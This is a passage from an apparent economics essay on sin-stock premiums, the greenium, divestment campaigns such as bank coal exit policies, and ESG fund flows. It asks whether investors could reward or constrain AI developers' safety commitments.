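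Hong and Kacperczyk's own calibration also mixes the effects of avoidance and risk. They used a simplified version of Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner's model to show that avoidance by 10–15% of investors could make sin stocks return about 2 percentage points more a year. They assumed that litigation makes sin companies' profits twice as variable as other companies', and that the investors who shun them can tolerate more than three times as much risk as those who remain. With 10% of investors shunning sin stocks, these assumptions give a gap of 1.9 points, but about 1.4 points of it would exist without any avoidance because the companies are riskier, so avoidance adds only about half a point.

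Half a percentage point is still far more than Berk and van Binsbergen's formula gives. If a tenth of investors avoid an industry that makes up 2.5% of the market, and its shares are as volatile as other shares and have a 0.7 correlation with them, the formula gives about one basis point.

Arthur Luo and Ronald Balvers argued in 2017 that a boycott may also raise returns on shares that nobody boycotts. The investors who remain in sin stocks own more of them than they would like, so they ask for a higher return on any other share that tends to fall at the same time. Luo and Balvers found this "boycott risk" premium across industries, and neither litigation nor neglect by investors accounted for it. A boycott of AI developers could, by the same mechanism, raise the cost of capital for the companies that sell them chips.

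### Why studies of polluters disagree

Polluters are a closer parallel to AI developers than cigarette makers are, because a company can choose to pollute less. Hong and Kacperczyk point out that a cigarette maker can do little about what it sells. The quantity of interest is the greenium, the expected return of green securities minus that of brown ones. It is negative if investors accept lower returns to hold green securities.

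Researchers disagree on whether green or brown shares earned more. *In Search of the True Greenium* (Eskildsen, Ibert and colleagues, 2025) cites twelve papers that found green shares did better, six that found brown shares did, and five that found no significant difference. In a 2024 survey of finance academics, 21% agreed that companies pursuing social and environmental initiatives have a lower cost of capital, 23% disagreed and 55% were uncertain.

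Changing tastes are one cause of the confusion. As investors come to like a company, its share price rises, which raises its realised return but lowers its expected return. If the required return on the $100 share fell from 8% to 7.75% over five years, the price rise would add roughly 1.8 percentage points a year to its realised return.

Economists have drawn the same conclusion from opposite findings. Patrick Bolton and Marcin Kacperczyk found that heavy emitters earned higher returns and concluded that investors demand extra return to hold them. Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor found that green shares had earned more in recent years, but attributed this to rising climate concern that had pushed up their prices. They still concluded that green shares have lower expected returns, known as a negative greenium. Realised returns alone therefore cannot establish whether investors demand higher returns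 from polluters.

The choice of measure also affects whether polluters appear to have higher or lower stock returns than cleaner companies. Researchers may classify a company as brown by its total emissions, its emissions per dollar of sales, or a rating agency's environmental score. Total emissions rise with output, so a company having a good year also emits more. Shaojun Zhang showed that emissions data become public only after a long delay, and that studies ignoring the delay in effect pick companies with good sales news that investors have yet to hear. After she corrected for the delay, recent stock returns were lower for carbon-intensive US companies than for cleaner ones.

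Most of these differences may be noise. Eskildsen and colleagues repeated the realised-return tests with 19 measures of greenness. Some combinations gave significant results, as some will by chance when researchers try many, but none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. They note that the 95% confidence interval in one prominent study is about 5 percentage points wide. That is far too wide to detect a greenium of a fraction of a percentage point.

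The competing explanations for polluters' returns resemble those for sin stocks. Investors may dislike polluters, or they may fear that governments will tax or restrict carbon, much as they fear lawsuits against tobacco companies. The returns may also reflect how well the businesses happened to do. A clean company's shares could also have a lower expected return because they protect their owners against climate policy, so even a well-measured greenium does not show how much of it comes from investors' tastes.

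### Reading the greenium from share prices

Researchers can avoid the noise in realised returns by estimating the required return from current prices. In the growth formula, the required return is next year's dividend divided by the price, plus the growth rate. If a share costs $100 and analysts expect a $3 dividend and 5% growth, the required return is 8%. Economists call this estimate the implied cost of capital. A change in investors' tastes doesn't bias it, because the new price immediately reflects the new required return. But the estimate depends on the forecasts. If analysts overestimate brown companies' growth by 0.1 percentage points, the method overstates those companies' cost of capital by the same amount.

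In May 2024, Eskildsen and colleagues combined this method with an average of many green scores and estimated a greenium of −25 basis points a year for each standard deviation of greenness. By August 2025 their estimate had grown to −39 basis points (95% confidence interval −47 to −30). The difference between the greenest third of companies and the brownest third was 82 basis points.

Eskildsen and colleagues' main change was to infer greenness from the holdings of sustainable funds. Investors disagree about what makes a company green, but a share has only one price, which reflects an average of their views weighted by wealth, risk tolerance and strength of preference. The study treats a company as greener in this average view when sustainable funds own a larger fraction of it. In its model, the greenium for any single measure equals the overall greenium multiplied by that measure's correlation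 with the average view. A rating with a correlation of 0.5 would have a greenium of about −20 basis points, so studies that rely on one rating should find a smaller effect.

The greenium was larger in countries with greener investors and became more negative between 2009 and 2022, as expected if investors prefer green shares. It was −18 basis points for corporate bonds and −19 for the overall cost of capital, which averages the costs of shares and debt. It stayed roughly the same size in comparisons between companies in the same industry. Studies of sin stocks cannot make that comparison because they classify whole industries as sinful.

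A much larger estimate comes from close shareholder votes. *In Search of the Causal Greenium* uses option prices to estimate that expected returns over the next year are about 7.2% lower when an environmental proposal narrowly passes than when one narrowly fails. Companies on either side of a 50% vote should be otherwise similar. But a lasting fall of that size is implausible. Even if the figure is a proportional fall, from 8% to about 7.4%, it would lift the $100 share to $124, and share prices do not rise that much when such a proposal passes. A fall that lasted only two years would raise the price by little more than 1%.

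### What companies think their capital costs

Investors' required return influences a company's decisions only if its managers notice it. Gormsen, Huber and Oh (2025) found in *Climate Capitalists* that since 2016, managers' perceived cost of capital has been 1 percentage point lower at green companies than at brown ones.

Companies sometimes state their cost of capital on conference calls with investors and analysts. Gormsen and colleagues searched the transcripts by keyword, read 110,000 paragraphs and collected 3,200 such figures from 1,200 companies in 20 countries. Each year they split the companies into a greener and a browner half by environmental score from the rating agency MSCI. The two halves reported nearly the same cost of capital until 2016. After that the greener half's figure fell relative to the browner half's, and the gap reached 2 percentage points in 2023. After 2016,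 only sensitivity to the market and debt levels, out of more than 150 company characteristics, predicted the perceived cost of capital better than greenness did.

Some large energy companies even use different costs of capital for their own divisions. Gormsen and colleagues went through 6,800 sets of investor slides and found 53 energy and utility companies that gave separate figures by division. Since 2016 these companies have put the cost of capital for green divisions such as renewable energy about 0.8 percentage points below that of neutral divisions such as electricity grids. The discount comes from the managers' own judgement, since there was no such difference when a regulator set the figure using standard finance formulas.

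The returns that managers demanded from green projects fell by far more, about 4 points. Some managers may have accepted lower returns because they wanted to expand in renewables, in which case the stated discount would be partly a justification for decisions already made. Gormsen and colleagues leave open whether the gap comes from investors' tastes, from risk or from managers' own views. The perceived gap has a correlation of 0.95 with the money in sustainable funds, but two series that both climb after 2016 would be highly correlated even if neither caused the other.

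### How both estimates can be right

The gap of 1 point and the greenium of 25 or 39 basis points are on different scales. The gap is between the average green company and the average brown one, while the greenium is the effect of one standard deviation of greenness. Gormsen and colleagues converted their result for comparison with other studies and got 0.75 points for two standard deviations. Two standard deviations in the August 2025 estimates give 0.78 points for shares and 0.38 points for the whole cost of capital. The 0.38 points is the right comparison, since companies' own figures usually cover debt as well as shares.

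So companies perceive a gap about twice as large as the one in market prices. Statistical error could account for much of the difference, since the 0.75-point estimate has a standard error of about 0.26, giving a plausible range of roughly 0.2 to 1.3 points. The periods also differ, because the market estimate averages over 2009–2022 and the greenium was smaller in the early years. But MSCI's score captures only part of what green investors look for, so the market gap along that score should be smaller than 0.38.

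Managers may also misjudge the return their investors require, because they have to estimate it and published estimates vary widely. Gormsen and colleagues put the estimates from 19 papers on the same scale and found that they ranged from brown companies paying 3.8 points more than green ones to paying 7.1 points less. A manager who reads that sustainable funds are growing could reasonably conclude that green capital is cheap and act on it, even if investors have barely changed the return they require.

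### What carries over to AI developers

Unusually few institutions own sin stocks, which made up only about 2.5% of the US market on average in Blitz and Fabozzi's long sample. By contrast, any fund that tracks the US market owns the AI developers Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. If the sin premium comes from investors' avoidance, it reflects decades in which pension funds and universities stayed away. For AI shares to earn a similar premium, those institutions would have to start selling some of their largest holdings.

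Opinions about an industry can change. Tobacco went from respectable to sinful in under twenty years, and Blitz and Fabozzi suggest that Coca-Cola and McDonald's could one day go the same way because of sugar and fat. Shareholders who owned tobacco companies during the change bore the loss, and later buyers got the higher return. If the same happened to AI developers, the fall in share price would directly affect those that pay their staff in shares. They could then borrow more, as sin companies do. Hong and Kacperczyk found that debt's share of financing was about a fifth higher at sin companies than at the typical company, perhaps because outsiders find it harder to identify a company's lenders than its shareholders. The greenium on corporate bonds suggests that lenders would also charge for bad conduct, though less than shareholders would.

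A bigger problem with the analogy is that investors classify sin stocks by what a company sells, so a company can't leave the category by promising to behave better. A tobacco company that markets its cigarettes responsibly is still in the sin portfolio. Suppose investors came to treat AI the same way and required a return 2 percentage points higher from every developer. The $100 share would fall to $60 for careful and careless developers alike. If a safety commitment also cost the careful developer 2% of its profits, its share would be worth $58.80, less than its rivals' shares.

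The greenium is a better model for how investors might reward safety, because it differs between companies in the same industry. If investors priced safety as they price greenness, they would require a return 39 basis points lower from a developer one standard deviation safer than average. That would raise the $100 share to about $115, enough to offset a commitment that cost up to 13% of profits. The estimate is generous because it assumes that investors care as much about AI safety as about the environment and can tell which developer is safer.

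Investors have much less information about AI safety than about pollution, and ratings disagree even on carbon emissions, which are measured in tonnes. The model by Eskildsen and colleagues suggests that if a commitment's real effect on safety had a correlation of only 0.3 with what investors on the whole regard as safe, the reward would shrink to about 12 basis points, and the developer could recover a cost of about 4% of profits. A company would then gain more from looking safe to investors than from being safer.

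Managers' beliefs could still matter when the market's reward is small. Gormsen and colleagues found that companies promised 10% larger cuts in emissions for each extra percentage point in the gap between the perceived costs of brown and green capital in their sector. This is a correlation, and the companies have yet to deliver many of the cuts. But it suggests that an AI developer whose finance department believed that safety made capital cheaper would be more willing to make commitments, even if investors barely distinguished between developers.

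## What happened when investors divested

Investors turned away from tobacco over decades, so there is no clear date when the avoidance began. But divestment campaigns have known targets, dates and participants, so researchers can compare companies under pressure with similar companies that were not. Economists have most closely studied the campaigns against apartheid South Africa and fossil fuels, especially coal.

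### South Africa

From the 1970s to the early 1990s, American universities, churches, cities and states sold shares in companies that did business in South Africa, in protest at apartheid. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, checked whether prices moved when lawmakers or shareholders announced new pressure, and when companies announced they were leaving South Africa. They found little discernible effect on the value of banks and companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's financial markets.

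Their explanation is that these companies had very little business in South Africa. A company that earned 1% of its profits there would lose at most about 1% of its value by leaving, and less if it could sell the business at a fair price. So share prices would have barely moved even if investors cared strongly about apartheid. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a boycott would affect companies whose main business is what investors object to.

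Lenders had a more visible effect. In 1985 Chase Manhattan stopped renewing short-term loans to South African borrowers, other foreign banks followed, and the government suspended repayment of much of the country's foreign debt. The banks feared criticism at home, but they also feared losses from political unrest, so the campaign was not the only cause.

### Fossil fuels

The campaign against fossil fuel shares began on American campuses around 2011. Its effect on share prices is hard to isolate, because the oil price halved in the second half of 2014, as the campaign was spreading, and that would have lowered oil companies' shares anyway.

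Fundraising is a more direct measure. Theodor Cojoianu and colleagues compared 33 countries from 2000 to 2015 and found that domestic oil and gas companies raised less new money where investors had pledged more divestment. But countries with many such pledges may also have stricter climate policy, which would discourage drilling on its own.

Investors who sell may also lose a useful influence on the company. Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2026) found that companies cut their carbon emissions when environmentally minded public pension funds owned more of their shares. The funds' presence did not lead to more shareholder proposals or more votes against directors, so managers may have tried to match the preferences of their owners. If so, an oil company could pollute more if such a fund sells its shares than if it keeps them.

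### Banks that stopped lending to coal

Coal companies are unusually vulnerable to losing funding. Mines and power stations cost a lot to build and take decades to pay back, and their owners usually borrow from banks that know them well. Green and Vallee (2024) argued in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* that if divestment works anywhere, it should work for coal.

Researchers collected 126 statements on coal from 82 banks, issued between 2014 and 2021, and scored each policy from 0 to 1 by the fraction of a fixed list of possible coal deals that it ruled out. The Japanese bank MUFG scored 0.14 because it ruled out funding only for new coal power stations and mountaintop removal mining. Barclays scored 0.93. It also refused to fund expansions, and it planned to drop companies that earned more than half their revenue from coal, a limit that would fall to 30% in 2025 and 10% in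 2030.

The banks largely did what they had announced. Among banks with policies, a policy one standard deviation stronger was associated with a 19–24% larger fall in coal financing after 2015. A bank might adopt a strict policy because its coal clients no longer want loans, so Green and Vallee also compared different banks' lending to the same company in the same year, and found that banks with strong policies still lent less.

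To see whether borrowers found money elsewhere, they calculated how exposed each coal company was:

exposure = sum over banks of (the bank's share of the company's earlier financing × the strength of the bank's policy)

The shares come from 2009–2013, before any bank had a policy. With both policies at full strength, a company that had raised 70% of its money through Barclays and 30% through MUFG would have an exposure of 0.69. With the proportions reversed, its exposure would be 0.38. Green and Vallee then compared companies of similar size in the same country, so that national climate laws or falling local demand for coal would not distort the result.

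The headline estimate is that one standard deviation more exposure cut a company's yearly borrowing by 20%, which probably overstates the loss. The probability that a company borrowed at all in a given year fell by 3.2 percentage points, or 5.6% of its usual level, and the amount borrowed by companies that did borrow did not fall significantly. Average borrowing therefore fell by closer to 6%. The 20% figure is larger because it uses the logarithm of one plus the amount borrowed, which makes a move from a large loan to no loan count as an enormous change.

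As far as Green and Vallee could detect, the companies did not make up the loss with new lenders or by selling shares. Their long-term debt and total assets also shrank. In 2020, Kevin Ball, finance chief of the Australian miner Whitehaven Coal, described his banking relationships as strong. By 2023 he was saying it was "increasingly difficult being a coal producer to attract external funding".

Coal power stations closed earlier too. After 2015, a plant whose owner was one standard deviation more exposed was 41% more likely to close in a given year. Exposure had not predicted closures before then. The plants that stayed open emitted less, probably because their owners ran them less. Green and Vallee estimated that the policies had prevented about a gigaton of emissions, not counting emissions from replacement power. The published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*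 puts the reduction at 0.62 gigatons. Green and Vallee also projected a reduction of 15 gigatons by 2050, about 12% of the cut in coal power emissions needed to keep warming below 2°C, assuming that the banks stick to their policies.

Stand.earth's *Three Years After Glasgow* found that Barclays provided 20% more coal finance in 2024 than in 2022, despite its strict policy. Deutsche Bank's coal finance rose by 151%, while UBS's fell by 76%. Stand.earth attributes the differences to the banks' policies. Insurance Journal's *Coal Loophole Undermines Bank Pledges to Cut Fossil Fuel Funding* (2025) reports that large US banks have left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a group with voluntary emissions targets, since December 2024.

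Chinese firms provided more than 80% of the loans and bonds for coal companies in 2024. Much of that money probably went to Chinese companies that never relied on Western banks, so the figure does not prove that borrowers refused by Western banks found new lenders. But China's large share limits what Western banks can do about coal worldwide. Gözlügöl (2025) warns in *Credit Substitution in Sustainable Finance* that when new creditors replace the old ones, the risk moves to less regulated lenders.

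### Selling shares and withholding new money

Selling existing shares only changes who owns a company, while refusing a loan may force the company to cancel a project. The South African and coal results fit this distinction, but the campaigns also differed in how many investors took part and how committed they were. Green and Vallee compare the coal campaign with several other lending campaigns that had much less effect.

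| Campaign | What investors withheld | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Mostly existing shares | Universities, churches, public funds | Little effect on share prices |
| Mountaintop mining | New loans and bonds | Banks that largely ignored their own policies | No effect on the mining companies |
| Operation Choke Point | Loans | A small set of US banks, under government pressure | Borrowers fully replaced the credit |
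| Banks' science-based climate targets | Some credit to polluters | Banks that joined a climate initiative | Less credit for polluters, no change in their emissions |
| Coal exit policies | New loans and bonds | Banks that had supplied 60% of coal debt | Less borrowing, earlier plant closures |

Withholding new money is therefore not enough by itself. The coal policies worked because the banks that supplied most of the industry's debt adopted and mostly followed them, and because borrowers could not easily switch lenders. Share divestment has had no comparable test, since no campaign has persuaded the holders of most of an industry's shares to sell.

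*Does ESG divestment cut emissions?* (Powell, 2026) describes a study by Ran Duchin, Janet Gao and Qiping Xu of 1,105 US plants that companies sold between 2000 and 2020. Toxic chemical releases at these plants did not fall compared with plants that kept the same owners. The sellers' environmental ratings rose, and their share prices rose by an average of 2.5 percentage points when they announced the sale.

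### Does dearer capital make companies cleaner?

A company that survives a rise in its cost of capital may respond by polluting more per dollar of revenue. Hartzmark and Shue use "impact elasticity" to mean the change in a company's environmental impact when its cost of capital changes. They measure impact as greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of revenue.

Their reasoning uses the growth formula. Suppose a cement maker can keep an old kiln, which would earn $5 million next year with growth of 3%, or invest in a clean one, which would earn $3 million with growth of 5%. At a cost of capital of 8%, each option is worth $100 million. At 9%, the old kiln is worth $83 million and the clean one $75 million. At 7%, the old kiln is worth $125 million and the clean one $150 million. Clean equipment usually costs more at the start and pays back later, so a higher cost of capital makes it less attractive.

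Hartzmark and Shue sorted companies into five groups each year from 2002 to 2020 by emissions per dollar of revenue. The dirtiest fifth emitted about 260 times as much per dollar as the cleanest. When a dirty company's shares returned 10% in a year, which makes raising money easier, its emissions fell the next year by about 8 tonnes per million dollars of revenue. That is more than the average clean company emits per million dollars. Clean companies' emissions did not change significantly.

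Emissions might also fall in a good year for reasons unrelated to finance, so Hartzmark and Shue checked whether the pattern held under other approaches. It held when they replaced a company's own return with the return of the rest of its industry, which the company's own environmental plans should not affect. It also held when they used the implied cost of capital and when they examined how companies with heavy debt reacted to a good year for their industry. Powell reports that in the 2026 version, a rise of one percentage point in a dirty company's implied cost of capital was associated with 6.2 more tonnes of emissions per million dollars of sales.

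The insurer Travelers emitted about 33,000 tonnes of carbon in 2021, and the building materials company Martin Marietta about 5.1 million. If cheap capital helped Travelers eliminate its emissions, the reduction would be smaller than a 1% cut at Martin Marietta. Yet sustainable funds mostly reward percentage reductions, which are easy for companies that emit little.

This measure, emissions per dollar of revenue, falls for a cement maker whenever the price of cement rises, even if its kilns run exactly as before. This problem affects the tests based on the cost of capital less than those based on returns. The measure also leaves out companies that shrink. Hartzmark and Shue accept that a large enough rise in the cost of capital would reduce a company's total emissions, as it did for coal plants. They also accept that divestment would not be counterproductive for investors who want less output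 regardless of the cost.

Most of Hartzmark and Shue's tests use changes in financing costs that had nothing to do with green investors. A company might behave differently if it expected cleaner production to bring its cost of capital back down. Hartzmark and Shue agree in principle, but find that sustainable investors avoided dirty companies almost regardless of whether those companies had recently cut emissions, so the companies had little to gain by improving.

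The effect is also small. An extra 6.2 tonnes is about half of one percent of what a typical dirty company emits per million dollars of sales. An increase of that size would require the full one-percentage-point gap that managers perceive between the cost of capital for green and brown companies. With the 0.44-basis-point gap that Berk and van Binsbergen calculate, the change would be negligible in either direction.

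Whether divestment helps depends partly on what customers can buy instead. Powell describes Hartzmark and Shue's calculation for two hypothetical companies, one dirty and one clean, each with sales of $35 billion and with a gap of one percentage point between their costs of capital. If the companies are in different industries, total emissions rise by 83,720 tonnes, because customers who need cement cannot switch to software. If they are rivals in the same industry, customers move to the cleaner one and emissions fall by 18,326 tonnes. Both changes are under 0.2% of the dirty company's emissions. *Tilting the Wrong Firms* (2026) also starts from the premise that making green companies larger does not always lower total emissions.

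### Could funders constrain an AI developer?

No large campaign over AI safety appears to have asked investors to sell their shares in AI developers or refuse those companies new money. The coal case is the closest guide to what such a campaign could do.

A refusal to fund would matter least to Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which can pay for much of their AI investment with profits from other businesses. Green and Vallee expect exit policies to have little effect on companies that can finance themselves this way. xAI can draw on SpaceX's other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic are more vulnerable because outside investors have funded much of their growth.

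If investors would supply *m* times the money a developer wants at a given price, the developer falls short only if investors controlling more than 1 − 1/*m* of that supply refuse. That threshold is half when twice the necessary money is available and 80% when five times is available. Even then, the developer could attract others by selling its shares at a lower price, so refusals would raise its cost of capital before they stopped any project. The 34% jump in Anthropic's shares at their debut suggests that many buyers had wanted more shares than they got.

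A few large investors may supply most of the money in a private funding round, so persuading two or three of them to withhold it could have a real effect. But some have commercial reasons to stay invested. Amazon and Google, for example, have invested in Anthropic and also sell it computing capacity. An investor that profits from a developer's growth as its supplier is unlikely to divest over a missed safety test.

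As targets for divestment, data centres resemble coal plants more closely than AI developers' shares do. Companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave have borrowed heavily to build data centres that AI developers rent, and a lender could refuse to fund one meant for a developer that lacks adequate safeguards. But a data centre can serve many customers, so its owner could tell the bank that it was building for cloud customers in general and rent the capacity to the developer later, which a coal plant's owner cannot do.

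A higher cost of capital could also make a developer less careful, for the reason Hartzmark and Shue give for polluters. Like the clean kiln, safety testing costs money now and brings benefits later, such as fewer accidents and more trust. A developer that pays more for capital would give those benefits less weight. But if enough investors refused to fund it, the developer might be unable to afford its next model, just as some coal plants closed.

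The results for clean companies apply less well to AI developers. An insurer has hardly any emissions left to cut, but even a developer with strong safety commitments builds models that could do serious harm. Cheaper capital could therefore pay for more testing, or equally for a larger and more dangerous model.

Customers can replace one AI model with another more easily than they can replace cement with software. By Hartzmark and Shue's logic, that is another reason to favour careful developers instead of avoiding the whole industry. To do that, investors need rules they can apply from the outside. The coal policies that worked relied on facts such as a company's share of revenue from coal or whether a plant was new. A bank could similarly check whether a developer has hired an outside safety auditor and refuse to lend if it has not. It could not easily enforce a rule against lending to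 developers that release unsafe models, since it would have to rely largely on the developer's own judgement of what is safe.

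## ESG fund flows and what the funds hold

Most individual savers who want their money to reflect their values buy an ESG fund, whose manager chooses companies partly by their environmental, social and governance scores. When savers put money into the fund, the manager buys more shares in companies that score well. If those purchases push up a company's share price, the company gains from its good conduct.

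An AI developer could earn this reward for a safety commitment only if the commitment raised the developer's score and the funds then held more of its shares than ordinary funds do. Savers would also have to care about the funds' ratings.

### How savers reacted to a sudden rating

On 1 March 2016 the research company Morningstar gave sustainability ratings of one to five globes to more than 20,000 mutual funds holding over $8 trillion. The best tenth of funds in each category received five globes and the worst tenth received one. Morningstar based the ratings on public documents about the companies each fund owned, so they contained little new information, but until then investors could not easily judge how sustainable most funds were.

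*Do Investors Value Sustainability?* (Hartzmark and Sussman, 2019) compares fund flows before and after Morningstar introduced its globe ratings. In the nine months before, flows had been similar across the rating groups. Over the next eleven months, five-globe funds had inflows of about 4% of their size, and one-globe funds had outflows of about 6%. The ratings moved an estimated $24–32 billion into five-globe funds and $12–15 billion out of one-globe funds. Flows to funds with two, three or four globes did not change significantly, and investors largely ignored the more detailed scores published alongside the globes.

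Only about 2% of the funds had an explicit social mandate, so the reaction extended beyond savers who had already chosen ethical funds. Purely profit-seeking investors could have cancelled it out by moving their money the other way, but the net flows suggest there were too few of them, at least over eleven months.

Savers may have bought five-globe funds because they expected them to earn more. The MBA students and online workers Hartzmark and Sussman surveyed predicted higher returns and lower risk for funds with more globes. Participants who said they considered environmental or social factors put more money into five-globe funds than their own predictions justified. The actual five-globe funds did not outperform in the eleven months after the ratings came out. So some of the money came from people willing to accept a lower return, and some came from people who wrongly expected a higher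 one and might leave once they noticed.

If savers react only to very high or very low fund scores, an AI developer's safety commitment is unlikely to change fund flows. Suppose a developer makes up 3% of a fund and a new commitment raises the developer's score by 20 points out of 100. The fund's average score rises by 0.6 points. Savers would probably not react unless that moved the fund into the top tenth of its category or out of the bottom tenth.

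### How much inflows raised prices

*Flow-Driven ESG Returns* (van der Beck, 2023) attributes ESG funds' strong performance in the late 2010s to inflows, rather than to the good conduct that many savers credited. Using data on institutions' trades, van der Beck estimates that every dollar flowing towards ESG stocks raised their total value by $0.70. This added about 2.07 percentage points a year to returns, and without it ESG funds would not have beaten the market from 2017 to 2022.

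The estimate depends heavily on how willing other investors are to sell as the price rises. The 2021 version of *Flow-Driven ESG Returns* put the effect at $2 to $2.50 per dollar, and van der Beck's 2022 version put it at $0.40. The versions define the affected shares slightly differently, but with a sixfold range, the size of the effect is still very uncertain. Its direction is the same in all three versions.

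Van der Beck argues that a company's share price rises while new money arrives, stays up while the money stays and falls when it leaves. Past returns therefore overstate what ESG investors can expect. Advisor Perspectives' *An Ominous Sign for ESG Investors* (2022) quotes his conclusion that without continued inflows, ESG investing has "negative expected returns".

The effect on any one company also depends on how much ESG funds' holdings differ from the market's. If Microsoft makes up 6% of both an ordinary index fund and an ESG fund, a saver who moves $1,000 from the first to the second causes one fund to sell $60 of Microsoft shares and the other to buy $60, so the price should not change. If Microsoft makes up 6.5% of the ESG fund, the net purchase is $5.

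### The reversal

US sustainable funds took in a record $70 billion in 2021. By the last quarter of 2022 they had net outflows, which continued for 14 quarters in a row. Inflows lasted longer in Europe, which has about 85% of sustainable fund assets. But in 2025 sustainable funds worldwide had their first year of net outflows since Morningstar began tracking them in 2018, according to its *Global Sustainable Fund Flows*. Funds of all kinds took in almost $1.7 trillion that year.

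| Period | United States | Europe | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −$20 billion | +$54 billion | +$38 billion |
| 2025 | −$21 billion | −$62 billion | −$84 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | +$3.0 billion | +$3.5 billion | +$3.7 billion, without China |
| Third quarter of 2026 | −$2.8 billion | +$9.4 billion | +$6.5 billion, without China |

The 2025 total overstates the retreat from ESG investing because large British institutions moved money from shared ESG funds into ESG portfolios that managers run for them alone, which Morningstar does not count. Without the BlackRock and Scottish Widows funds that accounted for most of these transfers, the year's outflow would have been about $29 billion. At van der Beck's estimate of $0.70 per dollar of flow, that would have reduced the value of ESG stocks by about $20 billion, which is small compared with the $3.9 trillion that sustainable funds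 held at the end of the year.

The American outflow is smaller in dollars but larger as a share of assets, at about 6% in 2025. Morningstar attributes it mainly to hostility towards ESG. Several Republican-led states have restricted the use of ESG criteria in public funds (*Market-Implied Sustainability*, 2025), and the Trump administration has openly opposed ESG. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed withdrawing its 2024 rule on climate disclosure (Lamont, Stankiewicz and colleagues, *Global Sustainable Fund Flows*, 2026). Many American asset managers have scaled back their ESG commitments.

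Poor returns are a competing explanation. Only 26% of Morningstar's ESG indexes beat their conventional equivalents in 2025, compared with 45% in 2024, partly because they held too little in defence and in the largest companies. Relative performance was even worse in 2022, when American savers began to leave the funds. The funds faced political opposition and poor returns at about the same time, so the flow figures cannot separate the effects of the two.

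Fund companies responded by closing 97 sustainable funds in the US in 2025, while launching nine, and they closed another 35 in the first half of 2026. In Europe, managers have renamed about 1,600 funds with more than $1 trillion in assets since the start of 2024, mostly to comply with new EU rules on the use of ESG terms in fund names. Most of the renamed funds kept the same strategy, so counting funds with "ESG" in their names would overstate the retreat from ESG investing.

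The recovery in 2026 has little to do with corporate conduct. American funds had their one positive quarter in the spring, taking in just under $3.0 billion. A single fund that invests in electricity grids took in $3.1 billion, and Lamont and colleagues link its popularity to the power needs of AI and data centres. Morningstar's *Global Sustainable Fund Flows Stay Positive in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the US total turned negative again in the third quarter, when $5.5 billion left actively managed funds and $2.7 billion entered index funds.

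### What this means for a ten-year commitment

A company that made a ten-year promise in early 2021 to appeal to American ESG funds would have seen growing demand from them for less than two years, but would have had to keep the promise for another eight.

Under the growth formula, if investors rewarded safety forever as they reward greenness, with a required return 39 basis points lower, the higher share price would offset a permanent loss of 13% of the developer's profits. If their preference lasted ten years and the required return then went back to 8%, the share would be worth only $103 today, enough to offset a loss of 3%. If it lasted three years, the share would be worth $101, enough to offset a loss of 1%.

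Flows are an imperfect measure of how long a preference lasts, because savers can keep a fund they already own without buying more. Rising markets lifted US sustainable fund assets to a record of nearly $398 billion in June 2026, despite the withdrawals. Sustainable funds make up about a fifth of all fund assets in Europe, compared with 1% in the US. A developer that depended on European shareholders could expect more lasting demand, but the large AI developers and their chip supplier are mostly American companies with mostly American shareholders.

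If savers' preference is temporary, a developer can also sell new shares while its promise is popular, weaken the promise after savers lose interest, and keep the money.

### The largest funds own the AI companies

ESG index funds already hold large stakes in AI companies. The table gives the percentage of each of three large American funds invested in five companies that develop AI or sell the chips and computing capacity it needs. The figures for the Vanguard social fund come from Stock Analysis' *Vanguard FTSE Social Index Fund Admiral (VFTAX)*, those for the iShares fund from Trackinsight's *iShares ESG Aware MSCI USA ETF*, and those for the other Vanguard fund from Vanguard (2026). Totals may differ slightly because of rounding.

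| Company | Vanguard FTSE Social Index Fund, February 2026 | iShares ESG Aware MSCI USA, October 2026 | Vanguard ESG U.S. Stock, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 9.0% | 7.3% | 8.2% |
| Microsoft | 7.4% | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| Alphabet | 6.8% | 4.5% | 6.1% |
| Amazon | 4.5% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Meta | 3.0% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| All five | 30.6% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

The iShares fund aims for roughly the same risk and return as the ordinary US index, so it cannot depart far from the market's weights. According to iShares, its index excludes companies involved in civilian firearms, controversial weapons, tobacco, thermal coal and oil sands, mostly above set revenue thresholds, but AI is not on the list. The rating agency MSCI gives the fund an A and ranks its ESG score above about 95% of comparable funds, so dropping an AI company over safety would do little to improve its rating and would make its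 returns less like the ordinary index's.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, is an exception. On 11 June 2026, the day before its shares began trading, MSCI gave it a rating of CCC, the lowest on its scale. *SpaceX's Brutal ESG Rating Gives Green ETFs a Told-You-So Moment* reports that about 100 exchange-traded funds soon owned the shares, none of them an ESG fund. Most ESG indexes exclude companies with ratings that low.

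This exclusion probably costs SpaceX very little. MSCI's *What the SpaceX IPO Means for Investors* (2026) simulated the company's weight in MSCI's main US index at no more than 0.58%, because only a fraction of its shares are available to trade. If every American sustainable share fund had held that weight, their combined stake would have been about $2 billion in a company worth well over $1 trillion. European funds could have added at most about $12 billion, even if they had put all their share holdings into US companies. Conventional index funds are likely to buy anyway, because MSCI confirmed that its rules for admitting large new companies early would apply (Randewich, *MSCI confirms early index inclusion rules ahead of SpaceX IPO*).

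SpaceX shares fell 4% in overnight trading around 22 June, after the press reported that MSCI had given the company its lowest ESG rating, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Slides Overnight* (2026). But ESG Post's *SpaceX shares slide after MSCI assigns lowest ESG rating* notes that investors were also reacting to reports of a possible $20 billion bond sale.

Anthropic went public after the dates of all the holdings in the table. An index that selects companies by ESG rating can include it only after an agency has rated it, and that rating will depend on what the agency measures.

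### Do ESG ratings measure AI safety?

For an AI developer, the question is whether testing its models more thoroughly or withholding one would change its rating. An illustration in MSCI's *ESG Ratings model update* (2025) lists some of the practices MSCI scores, including the scope of a company's information security certificates and its data protection programmes for suppliers. These practices protect customers' data, and a developer could score well on both without testing whether its model would help someone make a weapon.

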